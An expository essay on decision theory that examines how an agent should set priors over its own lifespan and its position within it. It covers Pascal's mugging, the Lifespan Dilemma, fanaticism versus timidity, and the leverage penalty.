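# Choosing a Prior over One's Own Lifespan and Position in Time

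## Beliefs about how long one will live and how far along one is

A prior over one's own lifespan assigns a probability to every length one's life might have, before some piece of evidence comes in. For humans, choosing one is mostly routine. A thirty-year-old who wonders about the chance of reaching ninety can look it up in insurers' tables of how many people reach each age, and nobody has verifiably lived past 122. The choice is harder for an agent (anything that holds beliefs and makes choices) that has no such table and might, for all it knows, live for billions of years. If it is near the start of a life that long, a choice it makes today could affect nearly everything that will ever happen to it. Epistemology, the theory of what one ought to believe, and decision theory, the theory of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, both bear on how seriously the agent should take that possibility.

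A *lifespan hypothesis* is a claim about how long the agent's life will last in total, and a *position hypothesis* is a claim about which moment of its life it now occupies. The agent can be unsure of either one without the other. Most people are unsure only of their lifespan, because they know their birthdays. The reverse is unusual, but a prisoner who knows the sentence is twenty years but has lost count of the years served is in roughly that state.

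An agent's beliefs about its lifespan and its position in that lifespan are separate, but they constrain each other, since nobody can be in year 5,000 of a 100-year life. Suppose an agent gives a third of its belief to each of three lifespans: 20 years, 100 years and ten billion years. If it then learns that it is in year 30, it can rule out the 20-year life, and the other two now get half each. Learning about a lifespan can also rule out positions. If a prisoner who doesn't know how long he has served hears that a court has cut his sentence to ten years, and he hasn't yet been released, he can rule out every position after the tenth year.

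So far this is bookkeeping and nobody disputes it. The dispute is over lifespans that survive the striking-out. Both the 100-year life and the ten-billion-year life contain a year 30. Does being in year 30 favour one of them over the other? It helps to write the two uncertainties as a product:

P(life of N years, and now in year n) = P(N) × P(n | N)

The first factor is the probability of a lifespan of N years. The second is the probability of being in year n, given that lifespan, and it must be zero when n is larger than N. People disagree about what the second factor should be otherwise, and about whether it is even a sensible quantity for an agent that has always kept track of its age.

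### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Most of what follows uses one example. An agent is in year 30 of its life and considers just two hypotheses: that its life lasts 100 years, and that it lasts ten billion (10^10) years. Each has a prior of one half, chosen only to keep the arithmetic simple.

A doctor then examines the agent's tissues for signs of ageing and finds none. Suppose this result occurs in 90 percent of thirty-year-olds who will live ten billion years and in 20 percent of those who will die at 100. These figures are the *likelihoods*, the probabilities of the evidence under each hypothesis. To update, the agent multiplies each prior by its likelihood, which gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for the long life and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for the short one. It then divides each product by their total, 0.55, so that the two add up to one. The results, about 0.82 and 0.18, are the *posteriors*, the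 probabilities after the evidence. They can serve as priors for whatever the agent learns next.

Only the ratio of the likelihoods affects the update. If 9 percent of the long-lived and 2 percent of the short-lived had received the clean result, the posteriors would have been the same. If the evidence is equally likely on both hypotheses, the posteriors equal the priors.

Ordinary evidence can overcome a very low prior. In *Pascal's Muggle*, an essay on tiny probabilities and enormous stakes, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) considers a hypothesis that needs 20 bits (20 ones and zeroes) to specify. A common rule, the complexity penalty, halves the prior for each bit, which leaves this hypothesis with about one chance in a million. Bringing it up to even odds takes evidence that is 1,048,576 times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Anyone can get evidence that strong in a minute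 or two by flipping a coin twenty times and writing down the results. Whatever sequence came up had a prior of one in 1,048,576, and the person who watched the flips is now quite sure of it.

The agent in year 30 could therefore start with a prior of one in a million on the ten-billion-year life and still come to believe in it, given evidence that is much more likely under that life than under an ordinary one. Thirty years of good health provide a great many observations, but most people who die at 100 were also healthy for their first thirty years, so the likelihood ratio is close to one and the observations barely change the probability.

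### The survival function and the expected lifespan

An agent with many hypotheses about its lifespan can conveniently represent its prior with the *survival function*, S(t), the probability that its life lasts at least t years. S(t) never rises as t grows, because any life that reaches year 51 has also reached year 50. In the running example, S(t) is 1 up to year 100, one half from then until year 10^10, and zero after that.

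The survival function also gives the expected lifespan, which is the average of the possible lifespans weighted by their probabilities:

expected lifespan = S(1) + S(2) + S(3) + …

To see why, imagine that someone pays the agent one coin for each year it lives, so its expected number of coins equals its expected number of years. The agent collects the coin for year t with probability S(t), so that year adds S(t) to the expected total. The expected lifespan is therefore the sum of S(t) over all years.

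In the running example, the first hundred years contribute one each and the remaining 9,999,999,900 contribute one half each, for a total of 5,000,000,050 years. Averaging 100 and 10^10 directly gives the same result. This figure is not a forecast, because the agent does not live for five billion years on either hypothesis.

The gap between the expected lifespan and what the agent should expect to happen gets stranger as the prior on the long life falls. If that prior is one in a million, the expected lifespan is about 10,100 years, even though the agent is 99.9999 percent sure of dying at 100. Ten thousand of those years come from the hypothesis that the agent thinks is almost certainly false.

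What matters in cases like this is the *tail*, the way S(t) shrinks as t becomes very large. Compare three priors:

| Survival function | Chance of reaching year 100 | Expected lifespan |
|---|---|---|
| S(t) halves every year, starting from 1 | about 1 in 6 × 10^29 | 2 years |
| S(t) = 1/t² | 1 in 10,000 | about 1.64 years |
| S(t) = 1/t | 1 in 100 | infinite |

Under the prior in the last row, an agent is certain to die eventually, since 1/t goes to zero, and it has an even chance of dying in its first year. Its expected lifespan is still infinite, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The sum grows so slowly that the first ten billion terms add up to less than 24, and reaching 100 takes about 1.5 × 10^43 terms. Someone who checked this prior only against lifespans of a familiar size would therefore find nothing odd about it. The first two rows show that a thinner tail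 doesn't guarantee a shorter expected lifespan. The prior that halves every year gives an agent a far smaller chance of reaching 100 than 1/t² does, but its expected lifespan is longer because it gives a higher chance of reaching the second and third years.

### Numbers too large to write out

Ten billion is a small number in this literature. Many of the arguments turn on quantities that ordinary exponents cannot comfortably express, and for these writers use the up-arrow notation of the computer scientist Donald Knuth. A single arrow is just exponentiation, so 3↑5 is 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 243. A double arrow repeats the exponentiation. The expression 2↑↑4 stands for a tower of four 2s, which one works out from the top down: 2^2 is 4, 2^4 is 16, and 2^16 is 65,536. In the same way

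3↑↑3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987.

As a number of years, that is roughly 550 times the age of the universe. It is also the last number in its series that anyone can write out in full, because the next, 3↑↑4, is 3 raised to the power 7,625,597,484,987 and has about 3.6 trillion digits. A triple arrow repeats the double one, so 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 3s more than seven trillion levels high. Numbers become too large to grasp intuitively well before this. Yudkowsky, who had used a quadruple-arrow number in a 2007 post, recalls seeing people online approximate it as "a billion".

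Numbers like 3↑↑↑3 matter here because they have short descriptions. A small program can compute 3↑↑↑3, given unlimited time and memory, so the hypothesis "this life lasts 3↑↑↑3 years" is not much longer to describe than "this life lasts 100 years". A prior based only on description length will therefore not give the two hypotheses very different probabilities, even though the lifespans differ by a factor too large to write out in full.

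### Everyone who grows old was young first

The puzzle about early agents, those making decisions near the start of what may be a very long life, comes from a reader's comment on Yudkowsky's essay *Pascal's Muggle*. The essay is mostly about other people's lives. In it, a stranger asks for five dollars and promises in return to save a googolplex (10^(10^100)) of people. Yudkowsky wanted a prior that would keep such offers from outweighing every other consideration, ideally one that could be built into an AI. The candidate he favoured was a leverage penalty, which lowers a hypothesis's prior in proportion to how much one's own choices would affect if it were true. The rationale, which he credits to Robin Hanson, is that very few individuals can be in a position to affect so many others.

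The comment came in an exchange about hallucination. One reader had argued that a person who sees the sky tear open should generally suspect a spiked drink. The reply was that the real question was how to repair an expected value calculation that does not converge to a finite total. In response, the commenter turned from the fate of strangers to the agent's own future, and noted that an agent early in its life is "uniquely positioned" to influence what comes later. That looks like the kind of special position that a leverage penalty exists to discount. But "every elderly agent goes through early life", so the probability that an agent will at some time make decisions at an early age is 1.

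The running example shows how both halves of this can be right. If we pick a year at random from the ten-billion-year life, the chance that it falls in the first hundred is one in a hundred million, so being early looks like an extraordinary coincidence. But an agent with either lifespan is certain to have to make decisions in year 30, so year 30 is no more of a coincidence for one than for the other. In terms of the updating rule, this *early-agent problem* is a disagreement about a likelihood. If the evidence is "this life contains a year 30", the likelihood is 1 on both hypotheses, and knowing the date doesn't change the agent's priors. If the evidence is "the present moment, out of all the moments of this life, falls in year 30", someone may want to set the likelihoods at 1 in 100 for the shorter life and 1 in 10^10 for the longer one, which differ by a factor of a hundred million.

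The commenter clearly leaned towards the first reading and mocked the second as an atheist's version of the immaterial soul. The comparison has a point, since saying that it was unlikely for *me* to turn up in year 30 seems to require a "me" that exists apart from the agent and could have landed in some other year. Still, the commenter wrote only that it was "not quite clear" that one could use the small probability.

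The commenter then suggested that it may be more reasonable to give a low probability to incredibly long lifespans themselves, "in the manner similar to the speed prior", which gives less weight to whatever takes long to compute. In the product P(N) × P(n | N), this lowers the first factor instead of the second. The agent doubts that it has such a long life at all, rather than thinking it unlikely to be at the beginning of one. A doctor watching from outside could share that doubt without any view about where the present falls in the agent's life.

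The effect could be large for the agent in year 30. Lowering the prior on the ten-billion-year life from one half to one in a hundred million reduces the expected lifespan from five billion years to about 200. But the one-in-a-hundred-million figure is only an illustration, and the comment, which is a few sentences long, gives no formula and doesn't indicate how quickly the prior should fall as lifespans grow. One can choose a figure by hand for 10^10 years, but the agent needs a rule to cover 3↑↑3 years, 3↑↑4 years, and everything beyond.

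## How very long lives come to dominate a decision

A one-in-a-million prior on the ten-billion-year life supplies nearly all of an agent's expected lifespan. An agent that maximises expected value, weighting the value of each outcome by its probability, would therefore plan mostly for a life it is almost sure it won't have. Lowering the prior to one in a trillion fixes the problem for this hypothesis, because the ten-billion-year life then adds less than four days to the expected lifespan. But the agent still lacks a general rule, because lifespans can grow much faster than the obvious rules lower their probabilities.

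### Why the complexity penalty doesn't keep up

One of those obvious rules is the complexity penalty, which halves a hypothesis's prior probability for each bit needed to describe it. Yudkowsky explained the problem with it in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). In this earlier version of the five-dollar story, the stranger threatens to use magic powers to run a program that simulates and kills 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless he gets the money. The prior is very low because the threat takes many bits to describe. Our world would have to be a simulation, running on a computer that can handle numbers of that size, and the stranger would have to be in touch with someone outside it. But nearly all of those bits describe the magic rather than the number of people, so the stranger can make the threat vastly worse while barely lowering its probability.

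Yudkowsky imagines a probability written as a decimal point, a string of zeros as long as the Bible, and then a 1. Multiplying a number by this probability removes a few million digits, about one for each zero. But 3↑↑4 has trillions of digits, so a life of that many years would still dominate the agent's expected lifespan. With more arrows, the lifespan outweighs the low probability by even more. Suppose each arrow adds ten bits to the description and so divides the prior by 1,024. Going from 3↑3 to 3↑↑3 years multiplies the lifespan by about 280 billion, and going from there to 3↑↑↑3 multiplies it by vastly more for the same reduction in the prior.

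Such remote possibilities cancel out only if the stranger is exactly as likely to kill the people because he got the money as because he didn't. One reader of the post argued that they don't cancel, because people keep their word more often than chance would predict. The same goes for an agent thinking about its own future. If one option raises the chance of a 3↑↑↑3-year life by one part in 10^1000 and the other guarantees a thousand extra years, the first has by far the higher expected lifespan. Yudkowsky was worried about an AI that reasoned this way, because if it strictly followed the calculation, it would have no reason to dismiss the mugger as a person would. Peter de Blanc turned a version of the worry into a theorem the same year.

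Blaise Pascal's wager, which recommends belief in God for the sake of an infinite reward, is easier to reject than a wager with a large finite reward. For every god who rewards belief, one can imagine another who rewards disbelief, and since infinite rewards are all the same size, one can argue that they cancel. Large finite rewards differ in size, so they need not cancel. In Nick Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's mugging*, Pascal hands his wallet to a mugger who says his own powers are "strictly finite".

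### The Lifespan Dilemma

Yudkowsky's *The Lifespan Dilemma* (2009) states the odds, so the agent can't simply disbelieve them as a person can disbelieve a mugger, and it makes the stakes the agent's own years. It builds on Wei Dai's argument that anyone who sets no limit on the value of a longer life must be willing to swap an 80 percent chance of a very long life for a 1 in 3↑↑↑3 chance of a sufficiently longer one. Dai took this as a reason to reject unlimited value. Yudkowsky noticed that a series of steps, each of which looks favorable, could lead a person to much the same kind of swap.

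The agent starts with a 20 percent chance of dying within the hour and an 80 percent chance of living 10^(10^10) years. For one penny, Omega, a powerful being whose offers the agent can trust, will replace these odds with a 79.99992 percent chance of living 10^(10^(10^10)) years. The agent's chance of survival falls by one part in a million. Its lifespan in years, if it survives, goes from a 1 followed by ten billion zeros to a 1 followed by 10^(10^10) zeros. Omega then keeps making similar offers for free.

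Each trade multiplies the chance of survival by 0.999999, so after n trades it is 0.8 × 0.999999^n. To find when this reaches 1 in 10^1000, set the two equal and take logarithms:

n = ln(0.8 × 10^1000) / −ln(0.999999) ≈ 2,302,360,798.3

Trade number 2,302,360,799 therefore lowers the agent's chance of surviving the hour below 1 in 10^1000. By then the promised lifespan is a power tower of about 2.3 billion 10s.

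The agent will still accept the trades if extra years matter less and less to it at any ordinary rate. If the value of a life grows only with the logarithm of its length, the first trade still raises that value from 10^10 to 10^(10^10). Suppose, much more extremely, that value equals the height of the tower of 10s that expresses the lifespan, so that each trade adds a single unit. The agent then accepts trades until the tower is about a million levels high, when one more level no longer makes up for a one-in-a-million loss, and it stops with a 29 percent chance of survival. But this measure of value is still unbounded, so it protects the agent only against towers, and Yudkowsky's Omega has "even faster-growing functions" to offer.

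If the agent regrets where it has ended up, Omega offers to give back the original 80 percent gamble for another penny, and the agent gladly pays. It has then spent two cents to return to where it started. To avoid this, it would have had to refuse one of the trades along the way, although every trade looked like an improvement when Omega offered it. Yudkowsky had firm answers to several related puzzles but wrote that this one "actually confuses me".

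### The devil's tickets

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) tells a similar story with smaller numbers. God gives a man on his deathbed a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that is good for ten years but works only with probability 0.999. He then keeps offering new tickets, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

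| Exchanges | Years of life if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 10^10 | about 0.99 |
| 693 | 10^693 | about 0.5 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | about 1 in 5 × 10^21 |

After 50,000 exchanges, the man predictably dies that night. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an introductory article on utilitarianism.net, points out that he could have stopped earlier with a better than 99 percent chance of living ten billion years. Yet every exchange increased his expected number of years almost tenfold.

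Beckstead and Thomas use the story to show that any way of ranking gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features. A theory is *reckless* if, for any guaranteed good and any probability above zero, it ranks that probability of some large enough finite prize above the guarantee. It is *timid* if, in some cases, no increase in the prize makes up for a slightly lower probability. It is *non-transitive* if it can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C. If a theory isn't timid, the devil can always find a next ticket that the theory ranks above the previous one. If the theory is also transitive, it must rank the final ticket above the first, which makes it reckless.

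Recklessness causes problems beyond the man's death. Suppose a gamble gives a 1/2 chance of two years of life, a 1/4 chance of four years, a 1/8 chance of eight, and so on. The expected number of years is infinite, so an agent that maximises expected years should prefer the gamble to any result it could produce. Whatever lifespan it wins, it will wish it could trade that lifespan for another play. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory implies this kind of preference for some gamble, unless it rejects an even more basic principle, that a gamble is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well in every case. An early agent might already be in such a gamble. Under the survival function S(t) = 1/t, the expected lifespan is also infinite, so an agent with that prior would be disappointed to learn its true lifespan, however long it was.

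A reckless agent will also prefer any chance of an infinite life, however small, to any finite life. Beckstead and Thomas point out that such an agent's main reason to avoid smoking might be to improve the odds of living until somebody discovers a way to provide infinite value, and that the awful experience of lung cancer would be a minor consideration.

Timidity goes wrong even in undramatic cases, though it looks safer. It arises most naturally from bounded utility, a measure of value that approaches a ceiling as a life gets longer. If ten billion happy years already come extremely close to the ceiling, consider an agent choosing between two bets on a fair coin. Option A gives ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Option B gives 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The extra happy years add almost no value so near the ceiling,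 so a timid agent may choose A to avoid a 50% chance of one more second of misery. Beckstead and Thomas think this is implausibly cautious, which seems right.

A ceiling also makes choices depend on things the agent can't affect. If the ceiling applies to a whole life, an agent that has already lived ten billion years gains almost nothing from another century, while one that has lived 30 years gains a great deal. An agent that had lost track of its age would have to find out how old it was before deciding what risks to take for another century.

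Someone with non-transitive preferences can approve of every exchange and still rank the first ticket above the last. But they will pay to make the exchanges and then pay again to return to the first ticket, as Omega's customer did.

Being fairly sure that timidity is right does not settle the matter either. Beckstead and Thomas consider someone who is unsure which theory of value is correct and handles that doubt with expected utility, giving each theory some weight. The combined utility is a weighted sum, so if even one theory sets no ceiling, the sum has no ceiling, however small that theory's weight. A tiny credence in recklessness therefore makes the agent reckless, just as a tiny prior probability of a long life can account for most of its expected lifespan.

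### Accepting a horn, or refusing the choice

Some philosophers accept recklessness, which most of the literature calls *fanaticism*. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues that the alternatives are worse, partly because someone who avoids fanaticism must let present choices depend on remote events that those choices can't affect, including events in ancient Egypt. Beckstead and Thomas similarly object to letting choices depend on events in distant galaxies.

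That complaint rests on the plausible principle that if one gamble is better than another, it stays better when we add the same faraway events to both. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, found that this principle leads to a contradiction. Take a gamble W that creates 2, 4, 8 … happy lives with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 …, and two gambles X and Y that have the same probabilities but create one life fewer. W is clearly better than either. By the principle, two copies of W, one here and one far away, should be better than X here and Y far away. But Russell links the gambles with an extra coin toss. On heads, X creates a single life and Y creates twice as many as W, minus one. On tails, they swap roles. X and Y each keep their original probabilities, but together they always create as many lives as two copies of W, so the two copies of W are not better after all. This weakens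 the case against timidity, though Russell shows that a restricted form of the principle, with stronger supporting assumptions, can rebuild the argument for fanaticism.

Rejecting fanaticism in every case is just as hard. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, considers an agent that always prefers some sure improvement to a small enough shift in probability, whatever the stakes. Suppose the improvement is one extra year of life and the shift is one in a thousand. The agent starts with 1,001 extra years for certain, and its future is divided into a thousand equally likely cases. A trade would add one year in every case but remove 1,001 years in case 1. The agent accepts, because it prefers a sure year to avoiding any loss that has a one-in-a-thousand chance. For the same reason, it accepts the equivalent trade for each of the other cases. Every case has then gained 1,000 years and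 lost 1,001, so the agent is left with 1,000 extra years for certain, one fewer than it started with.

Tarsney's own proposal lets agents leave some of these gambles unranked. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026), he develops it into the view that rationality permits attitudes ranging from fairly fanatical to fairly anti-fanatical, and rules out only the most sweeping versions of each. This view fits the arguments better than either extreme. It also allows two rational agents with the same prior over their lifespans to disagree about how much a remote chance of living 10^50,000 years should count.

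Other replies question whether anyone needs a theory for such cases. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) answers Beckstead and Thomas by noting that people have managed without formal decision theory for almost all of history, and can set it aside if it leads to paradox when values are huge. *Puzzles for Some*, an online essay, recommends letting chance decide when to stop. The man on his deathbed could draw a ball from an urn before each exchange and accept only if the ball is black. If nine balls in ten are black, he will make nine exchanges on average, which seems about right, but he has one chance in ten of stopping before the first and keeping his single year. A reader objected that it would be better to choose a fixed number of tickets, and the essay's author agreed. Neither method explains why the next ticket isn't worth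 having. People who will never get the devil's offer can do without an explanation, but an early agent has to give very long lives some weight in its everyday decisions.

### When nobody supplies the probabilities

The devil and Omega both tell the agent its chances, so it only has to decide how to act on them. LessWrong's reference page *Lifespan Dilemma* notes that in the mugging, by contrast, nobody states a probability. An early agent, like the mugger's victim, isn't told its chances. It has to choose its own survival function, so it can doubt that the long lives are available, an option the man on his deathbed lacks.

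Whether very long lives dominate the agent's expected lifespan depends on how quickly their probability falls as they get longer. Suppose that every tenfold increase in lifespan multiplies the agent's chance of living that long by a fixed number r. For the devil's tickets, r is 0.999. There are 9 × 10^n years between year 10^n and year 10^(n+1), and the agent reaches them with a probability of roughly r^n, so together they add about 9 × (10r)^n years to its expected lifespan. If r is more than one tenth, each stretch adds more than the one before, and the longest lives dominate without limit. If r is less than one tenth, each stretch adds less than the one before, and the total is finite. If r is exactly one tenth, the chance of living at least t years is 1/t, every stretch adds about the same amount, and the total is infinite.

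So an agent that values each year equally will act very differently depending on whether its r is 0.2 or 0.05. Its healthy years so far give it little evidence about which value is right, so the odds it assigns between a life of 10^50 years and one of 10^51 come almost entirely from its prior.

The problem already appears at much shorter lifespans. In 2021 a web developer tried to estimate the value of his life, given that advanced AI might greatly extend it. He gave himself a 60 percent chance of living to see superhuman AI and a 40 percent chance that the result would then be good, in which case he assumed he would live another 100,000 years. That gave him 24,000 expected years. At $500,000 a year, his life was worth $12 billion, which he rounded to $10 billion. The US has about one road death per 100 million miles of driving, so each mile carried an expected loss of $100, though he dropped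 a zero and got $10. From figures like these, he concluded that he should mostly avoid cars.

His guess of 100,000 years was deliberately cautious. He noted that even a 1 in 1,000 chance of living ten billion years would be worth ten million years in expectation, and that some people expected immortality, but he kept the lower figure. One commenter replied that the assumed lifespan could easily vary by ten orders of magnitude, and that a physically possible figure such as 100 trillion years would justify almost any precaution. If he used that figure instead of 100,000 and changed nothing else, driving one mile would cost him $100 billion.

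## The leverage penalty and the objection that everyone is young once

A driver who puts the cost of one mile at $100 billion has assumed that 100 trillion future years depend on his next trip. He could reject the figure by denying that anyone lives that long, or he could grant that such lives are possible and doubt that so much of the future depends on him. The economist Robin Hanson recommended the second kind of doubt for the mugger's victims. Others had suggested giving a low prior to any world in which vast numbers of people get hurt. In an October 2007 comment on *Pascal's Mugging*, Hanson wrote that it might be more promising to assume a low correlation between such harms and whatever a random person claims to control. A world may well contain 3↑↑↑3 people, but the stranger in the alley is very unlikely to decide their fate, and so is the person he asks for five dollars.

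### Counting who can be responsible for whom

The simplest version of the reasoning, on LessWrong's *Pascal's Mugging* page, is that only one person in X can be uniquely placed to decide whether X others exist, if those others have no such power in return. Yudkowsky worked out a more careful version in *Pascal's Muggle*.

Call someone solely responsible for an event if the chain of causes behind it runs through no more than ten people's decisions. Suppose also that no more than ten occasions settle how a person's life turns out, to within about 50 percent. Each person's fate then has at most 10 × 10 = 100 people solely responsible for it. In a world of N people, that allows at most 100N links between a responsible person and an affected one. Anyone responsible for X people takes up X of those links, so there is room for at most 100N/X such people. The chance that a random member of the population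 is one of them is therefore at most

(100N/X) ÷ N = 100/X

For power over a million people, that is one in 10,000. The tens are arbitrary, and other choices would change the 100 but not the division by X.

A prior this small offsets the stakes. If the probability of being able to save X people is about 1/X, the expected number saved is about one, whether X is a million or 3↑↑↑3. Evidence then raises that number in proportion to its strength. When Yudkowsky's mugger tears open the sky, the victim thinks the sight is at least a billion times more likely if the man is honest than if he is lying. The expected number of lives saved therefore rises from about one to at least a billion, and it would rise by the same factor if he had promised to save 3↑↑↑4 lives instead of 3↑↑↑3.

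The leverage penalty alone doesn't make the expected number of lives saved finite. A mugger could name any number, and if saving n lives has probability 1/n for every large n, each of these infinitely many possibilities adds one expected life. Yudkowsky therefore combined the leverage penalty with the complexity penalty. If K(n) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis that n lives are at stake, that hypothesis gets a prior of 2^−K(n)/n. Multiplying by n lives leaves 2^−K(n), and with a suitable encoding these terms sum to at most one.

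Hanson confirmed in a comment that Yudkowsky had understood the idea. He added that he hadn't thought about it much at the time and expected people to propose scenarios that would undermine it. Several such scenarios had appeared in the same thread.

### One person with a vast number of years

A penalty based on the number of people affected doesn't make a very long life less probable, because that life has only one person in it. A reader of *Pascal's Muggle* made this point with a man who goes on television, claims to be an avatar of the Dark Lords of the Matrix, and asks every viewer for five dollars. He says that when he shuts down the simulation in a few months, he will give those who paid an enormous number of years of happiness, and those who didn't as many years of pain. A viewer can doubt that the world is a simulation, that its owners would make such a weird request, or that they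 would send this particular man, but none of these doubts gets stronger in proportion to the number of years he offers.

Yudkowsky replied that the count works for causal nodes, the individual events in a network of causes and effects, as well as for people. In a finite network, a random node has at most about a 100/X chance of being in a unique position to affect X others. A vast number of happy years contains a vast number of moments of thought, each of which requires a physical event. If the man on television is honest, the few events that make up a viewer's decision control an enormous number of later events, and very few events can be in that position.

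Counting nodes also handles cases without people. Another commenter had asked about a machine that cares only about paperclips and is offered 3↑↑↑↑3 of them. The machine knows it isn't a paperclip, so it can't argue that it is far more likely to be among the things affected than to be the one affecting them. But paperclips and machines both consist of causal nodes. Someone else proposed a single moment of pleasure 3↑↑↑3 times as intense as a normal one, and the reply was that a brain would need a comparable number of atoms to feel it.

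A follow-up to the television case made the threat more mechanical. A man says he has invented an immortality drug and a self-repairing spaceship that runs on interstellar hydrogen, and has discovered that the universe will last another 3↑↑↑3 years. He threatens to give you the drug, tie you up in the ship and launch it unless you give him five dollars. It is unclear how the number of causal nodes makes him any less credible.

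One commenter thought it might be sensible to pay the man and sue him for fraud if he had no spaceship. Another pointed out that to last 3↑↑↑3 years, the ship would need a yearly chance of breakdown of roughly 1 in 3↑↑↑3, and that nobody could build enough ships, or test them for long enough, to establish this. That is a good reason to doubt the lifespan, and it doesn't depend on where in that lifespan the victim is. The reason is weaker for an agent in year 30 that hopes to reach year ten billion. Such an agent needs a yearly risk of death of around one in ten billion, while an ordinary thirty-year-old's is nearer one in a thousand.

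In the reply closest to Yudkowsky's, one commenter argued that if the threat were true, you would be very unlikely to find yourself at the beginning of those 3↑↑↑3 years, so finding yourself there is evidence against the threat. The commenter wasn't sure this argument works for different moments of one person, because the Yudkowsky of 2013 remembers being the Yudkowsky of 2012 but not the reverse.

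The uncertainty is justified, because counting nodes only establishes a proportion. Among X people, nearly all live without ever having power over the rest, so someone who knows nothing else about herself has some reason to think she is one of them. But a single agent lives through every year of its life, including the first. To turn the proportion into a belief about the present, the agent has to reason as if its present were a random draw from all the moments of its life. The reply about causal nodes depends on this *random-position assumption* but includes no argument for it.

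Yudkowsky tried to describe a reality in which the penalty would be literally true. Each possible universe gets an amount of realness that depends on how simple it is, and this amount is split among all its causal nodes. He called this realness "magical reality fluid" to remind himself that he was confused about it. Oddly, if living longer adds nodes to the universe, every node gets a smaller share, so an agent's thirtieth year becomes less real the longer the agent lives. The finite total is a reason to want this to be true, but it is hard to see anything else in its favor.

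### A line in which everyone has leverage

Another commenter questioned whether high leverage has to be rare. Suppose the mugger runs simulations of human civilisation one after another. In each, he approaches a few selected people and offers, for five dollars, to keep a dust speck out of one person's eye in each of the next googolplex simulations. Almost everyone refuses, and googolplexes of people get specks in their eyes that five dollars would have prevented. The commenter guessed that perhaps one node in a billion could have this much leverage, rather than one in a googolplex, because the world is a long line and nearly every point on it has a great many points after it.

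This gets around the limit of 100/X by breaking one of the assumptions behind it. The derivation assumed that at most ten occasions could settle any one person's fate, but each simulation in the line comes after a googolplex of earlier offers. Dust specks are not a convincing way to exploit this difference. If each refusal adds a separate speck, a typical simulation of a few billion people has to contain about a googolplex of them. If a simulation can contain only so much harm, and the harms simply add up, the average refusal can't do very much.

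But harms don't always add up. Suppose there are a million civilisations in a line, and each one can wreck the machine and so prevent all the later ones. Any earlier civilisation can prevent a later one, but each can be prevented only once. The first has power over 999,999 others, and the middle one has power over about 500,000. So half of the civilisations have power over about 500,000 others or more, whereas the limit of 100/X would allow only one in 5,000 to have that much.

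A life has this structure too, because an agent reaches a given year only if it survived every earlier one. In a ten-billion-year life, about half of the years have at least five billion later years depending on them, while 100/X would allow this for at most one year in fifty million. So an agent still has power over its own survival long after its youth, and a fatal mistake in year three billion would lose it seven billion years.

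Some choices are available only in the early years. If a life-extending drug works only on agents under 100, the agent can take it in only 100 of the ten billion years, and its position in those years is unusual. But the agent will have to drive carefully for as long as there are roads, so a penalty on rare leverage helps the worried driver much less than it first seems to, even if he accepts that he should treat the present as a random moment.

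### The early-agent objection, step by step

Year 30 of a ten-billion-year life is still unusual in its date. The comment that raised the early-agent problem denied that this should count against the long life, and its few sentences condense an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Every agent that lives at least 30 years passes through year 30, however long it lives after that.
2. It makes decisions in that year, using what it knows by then.
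3. So it is certain that the agent will make decisions in year 30, whether its life lasts 100 years or ten billion.
4. Evidence that is equally likely on two hypotheses doesn't change the odds between them.
5. Making decisions in year 30 is therefore no evidence against the long life.

The claim that old agents were once young is hard to dispute, and so is the rule about equal likelihoods. A defender of random positions can accept the whole argument and reply that it leaves out the further fact that *now* is year 30.

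Whether an agent is early or late in its life is easily confused with whether its life will be long or short. An agent that knows it will live ten billion years can find out whether it is early or late by checking a calendar, however improbable the early years seemed beforehand. The dispute is about whether learning that it is in year 30 also helps an agent judge how long its life will be.

Yudkowsky ran into both questions in an exchange about simulated beings. A commenter imagined a fairly small universe in which someone builds hypercomputers, machines of unlimited power, and uses them to run any number of happy lives. Each simulated being sees a tag identifying it as simulated. Someone who sees no tag can be sure that she isn't one of them, even if they make up almost everyone in her universe. Yudkowsky at first relied on that reasoning, which corresponds to using a calendar to rule out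 the later years. He then wondered whether the missing tag was also evidence against living in such a universe at all, since hardly anyone there lacks one. He noted, without settling the matter, that this sounded as if it would reproduce "Doomsday type arguments", which treat an early place in history as a sign that history will be short.

For the agent in year 30, with a prior of one half on each lifespan, the disagreement has the following effects:

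| | Random position | Every life passes through year 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of year 30 in a 100-year life | 1/100 | 1 |
| Likelihood of year 30 in a ten-billion-year life | 1/10^10 | 1 |
| Probability of the long life afterwards | about 10^−8 | 1/2 |
| Years the long life adds to the expected lifespan | about 100 | 5 × 10^9 |

In the random-position column, multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.005 for the short life and 5 × 10^−11 for the long one. The long life therefore has a probability of about one in a hundred million, so its ten billion years add only about 100 years to the expected lifespan. In the other column the long life adds fifty million times as much, although both columns start from the same prior and the same date.

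A longer life would add no more under random positions. If the long life lasts N years, its probability falls to about 100/N, and its contribution stays at about 100 years even if N is 3↑↑↑3. With any number of lifespan hypotheses, the general rule for an agent in year 30 is

expected lifespan = Σ P(N) ÷ Σ [P(N)/N]

where both sums run over the lifespans of at least 30 years. This is a harmonic mean, a kind of average in which the smallest numbers count most. Take an agent whose prior gives it a 1/t chance of living at least t years, so that its expected lifespan is infinite. If it treats year 30 as a random draw from its life, its expected lifespan is about 59 years. If it treats year 30 as something that happens in every life that gets that far, its expected lifespan is still infinite.

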